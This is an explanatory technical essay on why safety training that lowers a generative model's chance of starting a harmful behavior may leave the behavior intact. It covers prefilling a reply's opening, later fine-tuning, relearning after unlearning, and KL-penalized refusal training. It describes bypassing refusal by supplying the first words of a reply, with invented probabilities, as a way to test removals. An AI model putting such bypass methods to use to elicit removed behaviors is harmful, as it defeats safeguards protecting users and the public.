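# Removing a behavior from a generative model: which factor has to change

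## A behavior as a product of entry, staying and content

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of data and then produces new material of the same kind. Examples include image generators and large language models, which write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. For a given input, the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts or pictures it could produce. Each use draws one output at random from that distribution, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

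A behavior is a defined class of outputs that someone wants a model not to produce, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a poison or an image generator's pictures in the style of a living painter. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) express this mathematically by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to all harmful outputs for a given input and requiring the sum to stay below a small threshold.

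Developers routinely get that sum low for ordinary inputs. But it often rises again when circumstances change, because of what it consists of.

### Three factors

Models produce their outputs in steps. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and draws each one from a distribution that depends on all the text before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these conditional probabilities, as in the formula from which Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts:

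P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Many image generators also work in steps: they begin with random noise and take a little of it away each time.

Writing one joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions is called factorization. The formula above has as many factors as the text has tokens, which is too many to reason about, but for a given behavior one can group them into three:

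P(behavior) = P(enter) × P(stay, once entered) × P(content, given entry and staying)

When a user asks for poison-making instructions, for example, the model enters the behavior if its reply begins to answer instead of refusing. The entry probability is the chance of this happening in a given context. The model stays in the behavior if it does not break off, such as by turning to a refusal after two sentences. The last factor, content, is the chance that the resulting text belongs to the class, meaning that the instructions would work, rather than sounding confident but being muddled. The continuation mechanism is the conditional distribution that produces this content, together with the parameters (the trained numbers inside the network) that compute it.

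The staying factor is itself a product over many steps. At each step after entry, the model has some chance of leaving the behavior, called the exit probability. If this is a constant e over n tokens, the staying factor is (1 − e)ⁿ, so an exit probability of 0.1% per token gives a staying factor of about 0.9 after 100 tokens. Over many tokens, small differences in e change the staying factor a great deal. Kao and colleagues, who treat a language model as a Markov chain (a process that moves between states with set probabilities), use a toy example in which a model outside the refusal state moves into it with probability 0.2 at every step. If that rate held, only about 11% of harmful replies would go ten steps without moving into refusal.

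Real models seem to leave a behavior much less readily. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired each of 256 harmful instructions with one refusal and one harmful answer, then recorded the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each next token of the supplied reply. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off well above where it began. This is indirect evidence about exits, because a model that gives the exact next word a probability of one half could be assigning the other half to synonyms or to breaking off, and most text gets more predictable as context builds up. But the result fits a staying factor close to one for both kinds of reply, with replies tending to continue as they began.

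### A worked example

Suppose the entry probability is 0.2, the staying factor 0.9 and the content factor 0.8. Then the behavior has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about one request in seven. If the developer trains the model to refuse and the entry probability falls to 0.0001, the product falls to 0.000072, which is 2,000 times smaller. Anyone who counts harmful answers to ordinary requests will probably conclude that the behavior is gone.

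But anyone who runs a model on their own machine can write the first words of the reply and let the model continue. That sets entry to 1, and the product becomes 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reference model (the model before the edit) also gives 0.72 when the opening is supplied, so the training did not reduce the behavior in this case.

For comparison, another edit raises the exit probability from 0.1% to 5% per token, which lowers the staying factor over 100 tokens to about 0.006. A further edit damages the continuation mechanism until only one in a thousand completed answers is good.

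| Model | Entry | Staying | Content | Ordinary request | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.72 |
| Entry cut | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.000072 | 0.72 |
| Exit raised | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.8 | 0.00096 | 0.0048 |
| Content damaged | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00018 | 0.0009 |

Cutting the entry probability looks best on ordinary requests, about thirteen times better than raising the exit probability. When the opening of the behavior is supplied, it is 150 times worse. The numbers are invented, but the reversal does not depend on their exact values. A test on ordinary requests measures only the product of entry, staying and content, so a very small entry probability keeps the result low even if the other two factors are high.

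### Observing an entry and setting one

Supplying the opening and counting how often the model goes through with the behavior measures something different from waiting for the model to enter the behavior by itself and then counting. Work on causality separates setting a variable from observing it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that open umbrellas suggest rain, but closing them does not stop it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes two genes whose activity correlates equally well with a trait. Knocking out one gene reduces the trait because that gene is a cause of it, while knocking out the other has no effect because the gene and the trait only share a cause. Setting a variable is written do(X := x), and it cuts X off from everything that normally determines it.

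In a language model, the request is the shared cause of entry and completion. Suppose that on half of all requests the model enters the behavior with probability 0.39 and, after entering, completes it with probability 0.9. On the other half, it enters with probability 0.01 and completes with probability 0.1. The average entry probability is 0.2, as before. Of the replies in which the model enters spontaneously, 88% go on to completion, since nearly all of them come from the first kind of request. If the opening is supplied on every request, only 50% do. With other numbers, the spontaneous completion rate could instead be too low, which is worse. If training has made entry rarest on the most dangerous requests, records of spontaneous entries contain almost no information about what would follow entry on those requests.

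The gap closes once the request is fixed. A language model computes its next token from the text so far, and who typed that text makes no difference to the computation. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through the principle with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model of that expert's play, left to pick a box without knowing the location, will choose at random and then predict a prize with certainty, because in its data an opened box always meant a prize; the correct probability is one half. If the model can also see where the prize is, observing the choice and setting it lead to the same prediction. The request plays the part of the visible location. So an evaluator can hold the request fixed, supply the opening and measure what the model does next, which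 is a forced-entry test, and the result is what would have followed had the model written the same words itself. (If the model writes out reasoning before its reply, that reasoning is part of the text and has to stay fixed too.)

Schölkopf and colleagues also distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which alter the conditional distribution that generates it. Refusal training (fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that makes a model decline certain requests) is a soft intervention, while a supplied opening is a hard one. Fixing a variable bypasses the mechanism that used to determine it, including any edit to that mechanism, so the 0.72 returns in full.

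### Mechanisms that change separately

The worked example assumes that the staying and content factors kept their values while entry fell. Probability theory does not guarantee this. The factorization holds both before and after the edit, but all three factors might have changed.

The assumption is an instance of the independent causal mechanisms principle. As Schölkopf and colleagues formulate it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules, one for each variable given its causes, that do not influence or inform one another. This means that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. If this holds for a model's three factors, editing entry will not change the continuation mechanism, and measuring entry will provide no evidence about it.

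Their example uses the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, so the factorization that follows the causes is P(A) × P(T | A), the distribution of altitudes times the distribution of temperature given altitude. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so P(A) differs between them. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries, so P(T | A) should be nearly identical. The joint distribution can also be written as P(T) × P(A | T), but neither of those factors carries over from one country to the other. Only the factorization that follows the causes has parts that change separately.

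The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a conjecture derived from the principle, is that a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in one or a few of its causal factors. For an edited model, a reasonable first guess is therefore that only entry changed, though it may be wrong.

Under this principle, the rules that produce each part of a reply are independent, but the variables themselves need not be. For example, whether a reply begins with a refusal greatly affects what comes next.

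Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, use the available actions to determine how a system should be divided into factors, an approach that suits the engineering problem here. In their example, a child places a ball on a sloping track and two light barriers measure its speed further down. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes the distribution of starting points but not the relation between start and speed. Moving the barriers changes that relation but not the distribution of starting points. Changing the distribution of speeds while preserving the distribution of starting points given speed would require both actions, each adjusted to the other. By this standard, entry counts as a factor because supplying an opening changes it and nothing else. Staying and content count as separate factors only if some method can change one without the other.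 Whether the principle holds at all for a trained network, which computes every factor with the same parameters, is an empirical question.

### When a removal holds

A removal holds if the behavior's probability stays below a stated threshold under a stated set of interventions. Kao and colleagues require the threshold to hold for every input in a specified set, and this definition extends theirs to interventions other than changes to the input. All three factors depend on the context, so a reworded request or a long preceding conversation may shift all of them. Supplying an opening sets entry. Further training changes the parameters and can shift any of the factors.

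Removal is therefore always relative to such a set, and a claim that a behavior has been removed is incomplete unless the set is specified. With a threshold of 0.001, the model with the entry cut passes for ordinary requests and fails for supplied openings.

How large the set should be depends on who has access to the model, and larger sets quickly become demanding. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions about how a model mixes good and bad behavior, if a behavior's weight is lowered but not eliminated, some prompt can still elicit it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) describe the effects of safety training in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* as often fragile under later fine-tuning, including by whoever adapts the model next.

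### The methods by name

Developers have several standard ways to change a model's distribution. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model's parameters to make each next token in example replies more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole replies. Lambert (2025) describes the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, use people's preferences between replies to train a second model that scores them, and then optimize the first model for high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparisons without the separate scoring model.

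Unlearning means editing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that the word covers two goals, removing the effect of particular training data and suppressing particular outputs. They also point out that achieving the first does not guarantee the second, since a model that never saw a picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him.

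The KL divergence measures how far an edit has moved a model. It is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, and it is zero when the distributions p and q are equal. RLHF usually includes a penalty on this divergence to keep the trained model near the reference model. In the worked example, cutting the probability of entry from 0.2 to 0.0001 produces a divergence of about 0.22 (in natural logarithms) at the choice between entering and refusing, and none after entry. This pattern is called shallow alignment when safety training produces it.

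Anyone who has to remove a behavior, or judge a claim that it is gone, has three questions to answer, in this order:

1. Which factor must change? The interventions that the removal has to withstand settle this. If nobody can supply an opening or retrain the model, a lower entry probability may do.
2. Which factor did the method change? The name of the method does not settle it, since fine-tuning can in principle move any of the three.
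3. How would one know? A low count of bad outputs on ordinary requests is compatible with every edited model in the table, so the test has to set entry, or retrain the model, and then measure what remains.

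## When one factor of a trained network can change alone

Whether an edit to entry leaves the rest of a behavior unchanged depends partly on the text and partly on the network. A language model writes text in order, so earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse. However, the same parameters compute the refusal, the first word of an answer and the fortieth step of a recipe, so an edit aimed at one of these may well change the others.

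### Causes in the text

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) writes the choice of each token as an equation. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, a separate random number goes on top of each score, and the token with the highest total becomes the next one:

next token = the v with the largest λ(text so far)ᵥ + Uᵥ

Here λ is the model and U the random numbers. If U is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, the result has exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Refusal training changes λ, while a supplied opening replaces the equations for the first few tokens with constants and leaves the later equations unchanged. A forced-entry test therefore shows what the model itself would write after the opening.

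*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for working out which values of the random numbers U could have produced an observed text, then running an edited model with the same values. This suggests a strict test of whether an edit changed the continuation mechanism, which is to run the reference model and the edited model from the same opening with the same random numbers. If the edit changed only entry, the two continuations will match word for word.

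The choice of opening affects what follows, though. According to Ortega and colleagues, a sequence model treats text, including its own output, as evidence about unobserved circumstances. Their hypothetical fast-food chatbot generates a statement that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats that statement as information about the menu. Similarly, two openings may start the same answer, but one in the style of a chemistry textbook makes expert content more likely, while one in the style of a joke may lead to nonsense. Each opening has its own completion rate, so a forced-entry test needs many openings, preferably including some that the reference model generated.

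Whether an opening starts a behavior also depends on the text before it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) cut off a model's written reasoning at 240 points, added one sentence and made the model choose an action immediately. One version of the sentence asserted that the model's second choice was correct. The more probability the model already gave to the action it would eventually take, the less effect this sentence had (a rank correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation came from position, since confidence grows as the reasoning goes on, and controlling for position weakened it to −0.18. Whether the cause is confidence or position, if one inserted line fails to start a behavior late in a long chain of reasoning, that is weak evidence that a longer or earlier one would fail.

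### Causes in the parameters

For each example, gradient training calculates which way to move each parameter to make that example more probable, then moves it a little that way. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proved that, under a certain condition, this process leaves part of a model unchanged.

Their model consists of modules, each with its own parameters and each computing one conditional distribution. The data then change. According to their Proposition 1, the average gradient on a module's parameters is zero if:

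- the module learned its conditional distribution correctly from the old data;
- its inputs are the variables that really cause its output;
- the true conditional distribution is the same in the new data.

The model multiplies its modules' probabilities, so the log-probability of an example is a sum with one term per module, and each module's gradient depends only on its own term. If a module is correct and its true distribution has not changed, outcomes still occur in the proportions it predicts, so their contributions to its gradient cancel on average.

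For example, suppose a content module gives probability 0.8 to working instructions and 0.2 to muddled ones, and has a single parameter, the log-odds of the two. Each working example pushes the parameter up by 0.2 and each muddled one pushes it down by 0.8. If 80% of the new examples work, the average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If only half of them work, it is −0.3, and the module starts to change. (The zero is an average, so a small batch of examples will still jostle the parameter at random.)

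Bengio and colleagues then count how many numbers a model has to relearn. If variables A and B have ten possible values each and A causes B, the distribution of A has 9 free numbers, because the tenth follows from the rest, and the distribution of B given A has 10 × 9 = 90. When only the distribution of A changes, a model that factorizes in the causal direction, P(A) × P(B | A), has to re-estimate just the 9 numbers in P(A). A model that factorizes the other way, P(B) × P(A | B), has to re-estimate all 99, because both factors depend on the distribution of A.

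In 10,000 simulated runs of this case, covering 100 starting distributions and 100 changed versions of each, the causal model adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data both models fit equally well.

Let A be entry and B the content that follows. For a given request, entry is a single number, how often the behavior starts. Training data that change only this number leave the content module as it was. If the data consist entirely of refusals, the content module gets no examples. Restoring the behavior also requires re-estimating only that one number. So if only entry had changed, we would expect the behavior to disappear after a little training and return after a little more.

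But the proof also relies on each module having its own parameters, which isn't true of a language model. Suppose, at the opposite extreme, that one shared parameter raises or lowers the log-odds of entry and of good content together. A developer trains on refusals until the entry probability falls from 0.2 to 0.0001. This lowers the shared parameter by 7.8, so the content factor drops from 0.8 to about 0.0016, even though no training example involved content. Good content would then rarely follow even if someone supplied the opening.

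Sharing parameters can therefore help remove a behavior, because refusal training would have a deeper effect, but it would also damage whatever else depends on the same parameters. Real networks are presumably somewhere between the two extremes, and the proposition doesn't determine where.

### Why this factorization and not another

Any joint distribution can be factored in many ways, so a reader could fairly object that "the entry factor" may just be notation, and that a claim about which factor changed only describes how someone chose to write the formula.

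The objection is correct for a single fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues show that both directions, when fitted to the same table of counts, assign each pair of values a probability equal to its share of the observations. More data from that distribution will not favor one direction over the other.

The forward and backward factorizations of a model are equally good descriptions of it until something changes. Suppose again that a model enters a behavior with probability 0.2 and completes it with probability 0.72 after entering. Suppose also that one in a hundred replies that open with a refusal gives the content anyway. The backward factorization of the same model starts with the probability that the content appears, followed by the probability of each way such replies could have begun.

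| Factor | Before the entry cut | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: entry | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Forward: content, given entry | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Forward: content, given a refusal | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Backward: content appears | 0.152 | 0.010 |
| Backward: entry, given that content appeared | 0.947 | 0.007 |

The forward and backward descriptions are both correct before and after the edit. The edit changes one number in the forward description, but it requires changes throughout the backward one.

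Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, proved a general version of this for two variables. Data from one unchanging source cannot reveal which variable is the cause. Data from several settings can, provided that either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism linking cause to effect varies between settings. It is enough for one of them to vary. (The theorem assumes that separate, statistically independent parameters govern the two, which is a version of the independent causal mechanisms principle.)

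The direction doesn't have to be inferred for a language model, because the order of writing determines it. Where entry ends is still a choice. It could end at the first token, the first sentence or the point where the model has listed its first ingredient. By Janzing and Garrido Mejia's standard, a boundary is good if some action changes the factor on one side of it and not the other.

### When the speed argument fails

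Bengio and colleagues explained fast adaptation by the number of parameters to relearn. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found this explanation incomplete, since the standard guarantees for gradient training typically do not depend on how many parameters have to move. What matters in those guarantees is distance. After T training steps, the expected KL divergence between the target distribution and the model is at most

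(D²/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where D is the distance in parameter space from the starting point to the target, c sets the step size and B limits the size of the gradients. Two models that differ only in how they factorize the same distribution will differ mainly in D.

Le Priol and colleagues proved that if a cause and an effect have K values each and the cause changes, the causal model's squared distance to the target is at least K times smaller than that of the model with the arrow reversed. This supports the original argument. But they also studied changes to the effect, in the case where its new distribution doesn't depend on the cause. There, the causal model is closer to the target only if the new distribution lies within a certain ball. Outside the ball, the reversed model is closer.

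The simulations used variables with 20 values and 100 random starting distributions. In one set, the backward model adapted faster when the effect changed, but the causal model did better on an equal mix of changes to the cause and changes to the effect. In another set, with sparser distributions, the causal model had a slight advantage when the cause changed, and neither model had a consistent advantage when the effect changed.

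For a behavior, entry is the cause and content is the effect, so the argument for a quick return applies to edits to entry. It supports no general prediction about edits to content.

Although entry is only one number, it may take longer to restore after a larger cut. Cutting entry from 0.2 to 0.01 moves its log-odds by 3.2, and cutting it to 0.0001 moves them by 7.8, which makes the squared distance about six times larger. If the bound is a fair guide to real training, the larger cut takes longer to undo. A behavior can also come back quickly because its content was only slightly damaged. Speed of recovery alone therefore doesn't show which factor was changed, which matters for the relearning tests in a later section.

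The locality of parameter updates may be a more dependable sign than the speed of adaptation. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compared causal models with other modular models and with non-modular ones. The causal models adapted only slightly faster than the other modular models, but their parameter updates were concentrated in the modules whose mechanisms had changed.

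### Image generators

These results all concern models built from modules. Ordinary training may or may not produce anything similar in a network that nobody divided in advance.

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) looked for modules in image generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers. Each layer contains many channels, grids of numbers that respond to different visual features. They call a group of channels modular if every setting it can take is compatible with every setting of the other channels in the layer.

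To test this, they generated two faces, copied the values of one group of channels from the second face into the first, and ran the remaining layers to produce an image. They had grouped the channels automatically by measuring which part of the image each one affected. In a generator trained on photographs of celebrities, the channels fell into three groups, for background, face and hair. Repeated runs of the grouping agreed on more than 90% of the channels, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups. Copying the face group put the second person's features under the first person's hair without visible seams.

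The method also worked on BigGAN, a much larger generator trained on about a thousand kinds of object, where it produced an image of a teddy bear in a koala's tree. Getting a clear effect in that network and in another deep one required replacing channels in two successive layers, so the features were not confined to one layer. The abstract of the published version of *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* accordingly claims modularity only "to a certain degree".

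A transplant changes the values passing through a network but not its parameters. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also edited parameters. It changed one factor of a trained face generator alone by editing weights in the last layer. This gave people fluorescent hair, which is very rare in the training photographs, without changing their haircuts.

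The same work explains why one can't count on this. Many different combinations of layers can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose two layers multiply their input by a and b, and fitting the data requires ab = 4. Then 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 fit equally well. Besserve and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, slowly drifts along the set of perfect solutions towards the one where both layers are equal. Knowing one layer then tells you the other, which violates the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

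A face generator showed signs of this drift. After 10,000 training steps, stretching the values in one middle layer moved the eyes apart and mostly kept each eye its normal size, which is consistent with that layer handling the arrangement of features. Stretching a later layer caused slight artifacts, which were clearly worse after another 40,000 steps. Adding a training term that rewarded independence between layers limited the damage. So longer training can make a network's parts harder to change separately, even while its output still looks fine.

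### Language models

Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to build the modules into the architecture in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* They combined several copies of the language model LLaMA2-7B, each with its own small set of trainable weights. A router sent each input to one of two specialist copies, a general copy processed every input, and a shared final layer merged their outputs into a prediction. An extra training term penalized information shared by the general copy and the specialists.

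They trained this system on one set of reasoning puzzles and then on a harder set, and measured how much of the first skill it kept. The puzzles came in two formats, symbols and ordinary words. The table compares the system's accuracy on the first set with that of a single LLaMA2-7B with ordinary fine-tuning.

| | Symbols, before | Symbols, after | Words, before | Words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
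| Separate modules | 95% | 90% | 65% | 9% |
| Single network | 89% | 38% | 83% | 8% |

With symbols, the modules worked as intended. The router did not send the new puzzles to the old specialists, so their weights did not change and the modular network kept the skill. With words, it lost the skill almost as completely as the single network did. Gendron and colleagues attribute the loss to the shared merging layer, which the second round of training did change. They ran each training only once, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the results still show that a behavior can be missing while a module it depends on is intact. Anyone who repairs the shared layer may then get the behavior back.

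Even with the penalty, the copies stayed correlated, especially at test time. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the copies all still relied on a common mechanism from the original pretraining.

The most direct evidence on what fine-tuning changes comes from small models whose contents are known. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a model to count letters in strings, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model mostly learned to keep counting a and add one, rather than to count b.

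Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. Several kinds of evidence pointed to it:

- Removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a, and accuracy on the new task fell accordingly.
- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model.
- Fine-tuning in the reverse direction restored the old task in about 3,000 steps. A model that had only ever learned to count b needed 4,500, and only managed it with larger steps.

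The last difference is fairly small. It was much larger when pretraining had included plenty of practice on b, and the old task then returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

They repeated the reversal on models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to start again. Under one removal method, 12% of stories still had a twist after the removal. Thirty steps of reverse training raised this to 56% or 44%, depending on the removal's learning rate (the size of the training steps). A control model pretrained without twists also started at 12%, and reached 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81%, against 44% for the control. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, but under every method they tried, the removed behavior returned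 faster than the control learned it.

These results show the old mechanism surviving under a small change. That change was not always to entry, since adding one to a count happens after the counting. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at either a hundredth or a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, and the old computation changed in some cases at the larger rate. How much of the old computation a method changes therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the training objective. The models were tiny by current standards, but a pruning study of harmful responses, described under "Measuring what refusal training changed", takes a similar approach to chat models.

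### Checking independence in both directions

Since the theory does not settle whether two factors will change separately in a given model, one has to check. Jain and colleagues suggest that results on adaptation speed could make their reversal test formal, but in view of what Le Priol and colleagues found, it is safer to measure each factor directly:

1. Put a number on both factors, using a fixed set of requests. Ordinary replies give the entry probability, and a forced-entry test, averaged over many openings, gives the completion rate.
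2. Measure the noise. Train a copy of the reference model on samples of its own output, for as many steps as the real edit will take. The average gradient at the start is zero, even in a network that shares all its parameters, so any movement in the two numbers gives an idea of how much to ignore.
3. Edit entry and measure completion. Train a second copy on data with many more refusals, and leave the remaining examples of the behavior exactly as the reference model wrote them.
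4. Go back to the reference model, edit the content and measure entry. The training data should start the behavior as often as before but continue it differently, for example with instructions that do not work.
5. Repeat both edits with a larger learning rate.

Suppose the entry edit lowers the entry probability from 0.2 to 0.0001 but the completion rate only from 0.72 to 0.70, and the completion rate in the noise run is 0.71. Then the entry probability can change alone, and more training of the same kind will mostly lower it further. If the completion rate had fallen to 0.1, refusal training would also be changing the later factors, and it would be worth checking which other abilities had declined with them.

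The reverse edit can give a different answer. Suppose it lowers the completion rate from 0.72 to 0.001 and entry from 0.2 to 0.05, although the training data kept entry constant. The model has then become less likely to start as well as less able to finish. Supplying an opening would bypass the lower entry rate but still produce nothing useful, so this dependence doesn't weaken the removal. It does distort the measurement, because a test on ordinary requests would show a nearly 3,000-fold reduction, four times the reduction in the completion rate alone.

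## Predicting which factor refusal training will change

When entry and content can change separately, a developer needs to know which one a given kind of training will change. The developer can partly predict this from the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, before measuring a model.

### The optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on refusals gives each reply y a reward r(y), which is low for harmful replies, and charges a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For one fixed request, the objective is

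J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and the sums run over all possible replies. The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets its price.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device that here keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

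r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total one. The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this view training can fail in two separate ways. The reward can define the wrong target distribution, or the training can fail to reach the target.

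Suppose the reward has only two values, one for replies that belong to the behavior and another, higher by a gap g, for all other replies. The formula then multiplies every reply within the behavior by the same number, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were. Only the odds of the whole class shift:

odds*(behavior) = odds_ref(behavior) × exp(−g/β)

If the reference model produces the behavior with probability 0.30, its odds are 0.43. A gap of 10β multiplies them by e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, and the probability falls to about 0.00002. The few harmful replies that remain come from the same distribution as before. Korbak and colleagues describe the limiting case, a chatbot that must never curse. Every reply containing a curse gets probability zero, and the rest keep their original relative probabilities.

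Real training may not preserve those proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β shrinks, the optimum for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the reference model restricted to acceptable outputs. But a real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, and then a small β favors models that put most of their probability on a few acceptable outputs. In a toy case with three acceptable outputs out of five, one candidate stayed close to the restricted reference model but produced unacceptable outputs 7% of the time. Another put 88% of its probability on a single output and produced unacceptable ones 2% of the time. For small enough β, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. The equivalent in refusal training would be one stock refusal in place of the many replies the reference model might have given.

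The penalty also barely protects the behavior's content. The KL divergence is the sum of three parts: the divergence in how often the behavior occurs, the divergence within the behavior times its new probability, and the divergence within everything else times its new probability. If the behavior's new probability is 0.00002, a divergence of 10 within it would make the recipes unrecognizable but add only 0.0002β to the penalty. The reward therefore doesn't favor changing the continuation mechanism, and the penalty barely discourages it. How much the mechanism changes depends mostly on how many parameters it shares with what training does change.

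### The exact optimum would turn back

Refusal training may change more than entry, because the reward applies to whole replies, and a reply can start badly and still end in a refusal.

Suppose the reference model opens badly on 30.6% of requests and turns back after 2% of those openings, so the probability of a harmful reply is again 0.30. Suppose also that the grader counts a reply that turns back as harmless. The formula for the optimum applies to the continuations of any given opening as well as to whole replies. After a bad opening, the odds of turning back are 0.02/0.98 in the reference model. A gap of 10β multiplies these odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the probability of turning back to 99.8%.

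Bad openings also become rarer, but only to about 0.9% of replies, because an opening that the model nearly always abandons reduces reward only slightly. At the exact optimum, entry falls by a factor of 35 and the rate of completion after entry falls by a factor of 440, which is the opposite of shallow alignment.

So the optimum alone does not imply shallow alignment, and an argument for it needs a further premise. One candidate is that the grader penalizes every reply with a bad opening, whatever comes next. All continuations of a bad opening then earn the same reward, and the probability of turning back stays at 2%. The other candidate is that bad openings almost never occur in training, so training stops long before it reaches the optimum.

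### Where the gradient comes from

Young's explanation of shallow alignment relies on settled harm. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young observes that this sequence is a martingale, so its expected next value always equals its present value. In the running example, h starts at 0.30. It rises to 0.98 after a bad opening and falls to 0 after any other, and the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.30.

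The jumps at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of harm is the sum of the variances from each position. Young calls a position's contribution its harm information. Here the total variance is 0.21, with 0.204 from the opening and 0.006 from everything later.

The gradient of expected harm, the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, splits up in the same way:

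∇E[harm] = Σ_t E_prefix[ Cov( h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | prefix) ) ]

The term ∇ log P(y_t | prefix) is the direction that makes the token y_t more probable. Its covariance with h_t measures whether the tokens that a given direction makes more probable also tend to raise expected harm. Jumps at earlier positions drop out because the prefix already fixes them, and later ones drop out because they average to zero. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero.

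Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of opening tokens that determine the harm score, and proves that positions past it contribute nothing to the gradient. Where the harm score is almost determined, the size of a position's contribution is at most the square root of its harm information times a measure of how strongly the next-token distribution responds to the parameters.

Young concludes from this that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimization. This holds if the horizon is short, but it is too strong as a general claim. In the running example, the horizon lies past the opening because 2% of bad openings lead to a harmless reply. A related result, that a trained model's divergence from the reference follows harm information, assumes that harm has a small weight relative to the penalty, whereas a gap of 10β gives it a weight of 10.

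The horizon depends on the model as well as the grader. If a model never refuses once it has started to comply, the opening of its response determines the grade, even under a grader that would have accepted a late refusal.

### How often training visits a bad opening

The average over prefixes in Young's formula is over prefixes that the model in training generates. A position that follows a rare opening therefore has a small weight, even if much remains to be decided there. With q for the probability of a bad opening and r for the probability of turning back after it, the push towards turning back is

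q × r(1 − r) × (harm of going on − harm of turning back)

if the log-odds of turning back have a parameter of their own. At the start this is 0.306 × 0.0196 × 1, or 0.006. The corresponding push against bad openings is q(1 − q) × 0.98, or 0.208, about 35 times larger. Both shrink as bad openings become rare, so turning back does not catch up.

If we follow these two gradients with no KL penalty until the log-odds of a bad opening have fallen by 10, the probability of turning back rises only from 2% to 2.5%. The table compares this result with the two exact optima.

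| Model | Opens badly | Turns back after a bad opening | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.306 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Exact optimum, late refusal counts as harmless | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.00002 |
| Exact optimum, any bad opening counts as harmful | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Gradient descent, late refusal counts as harmless | 0.00002 | 0.025 | 0.00002 |

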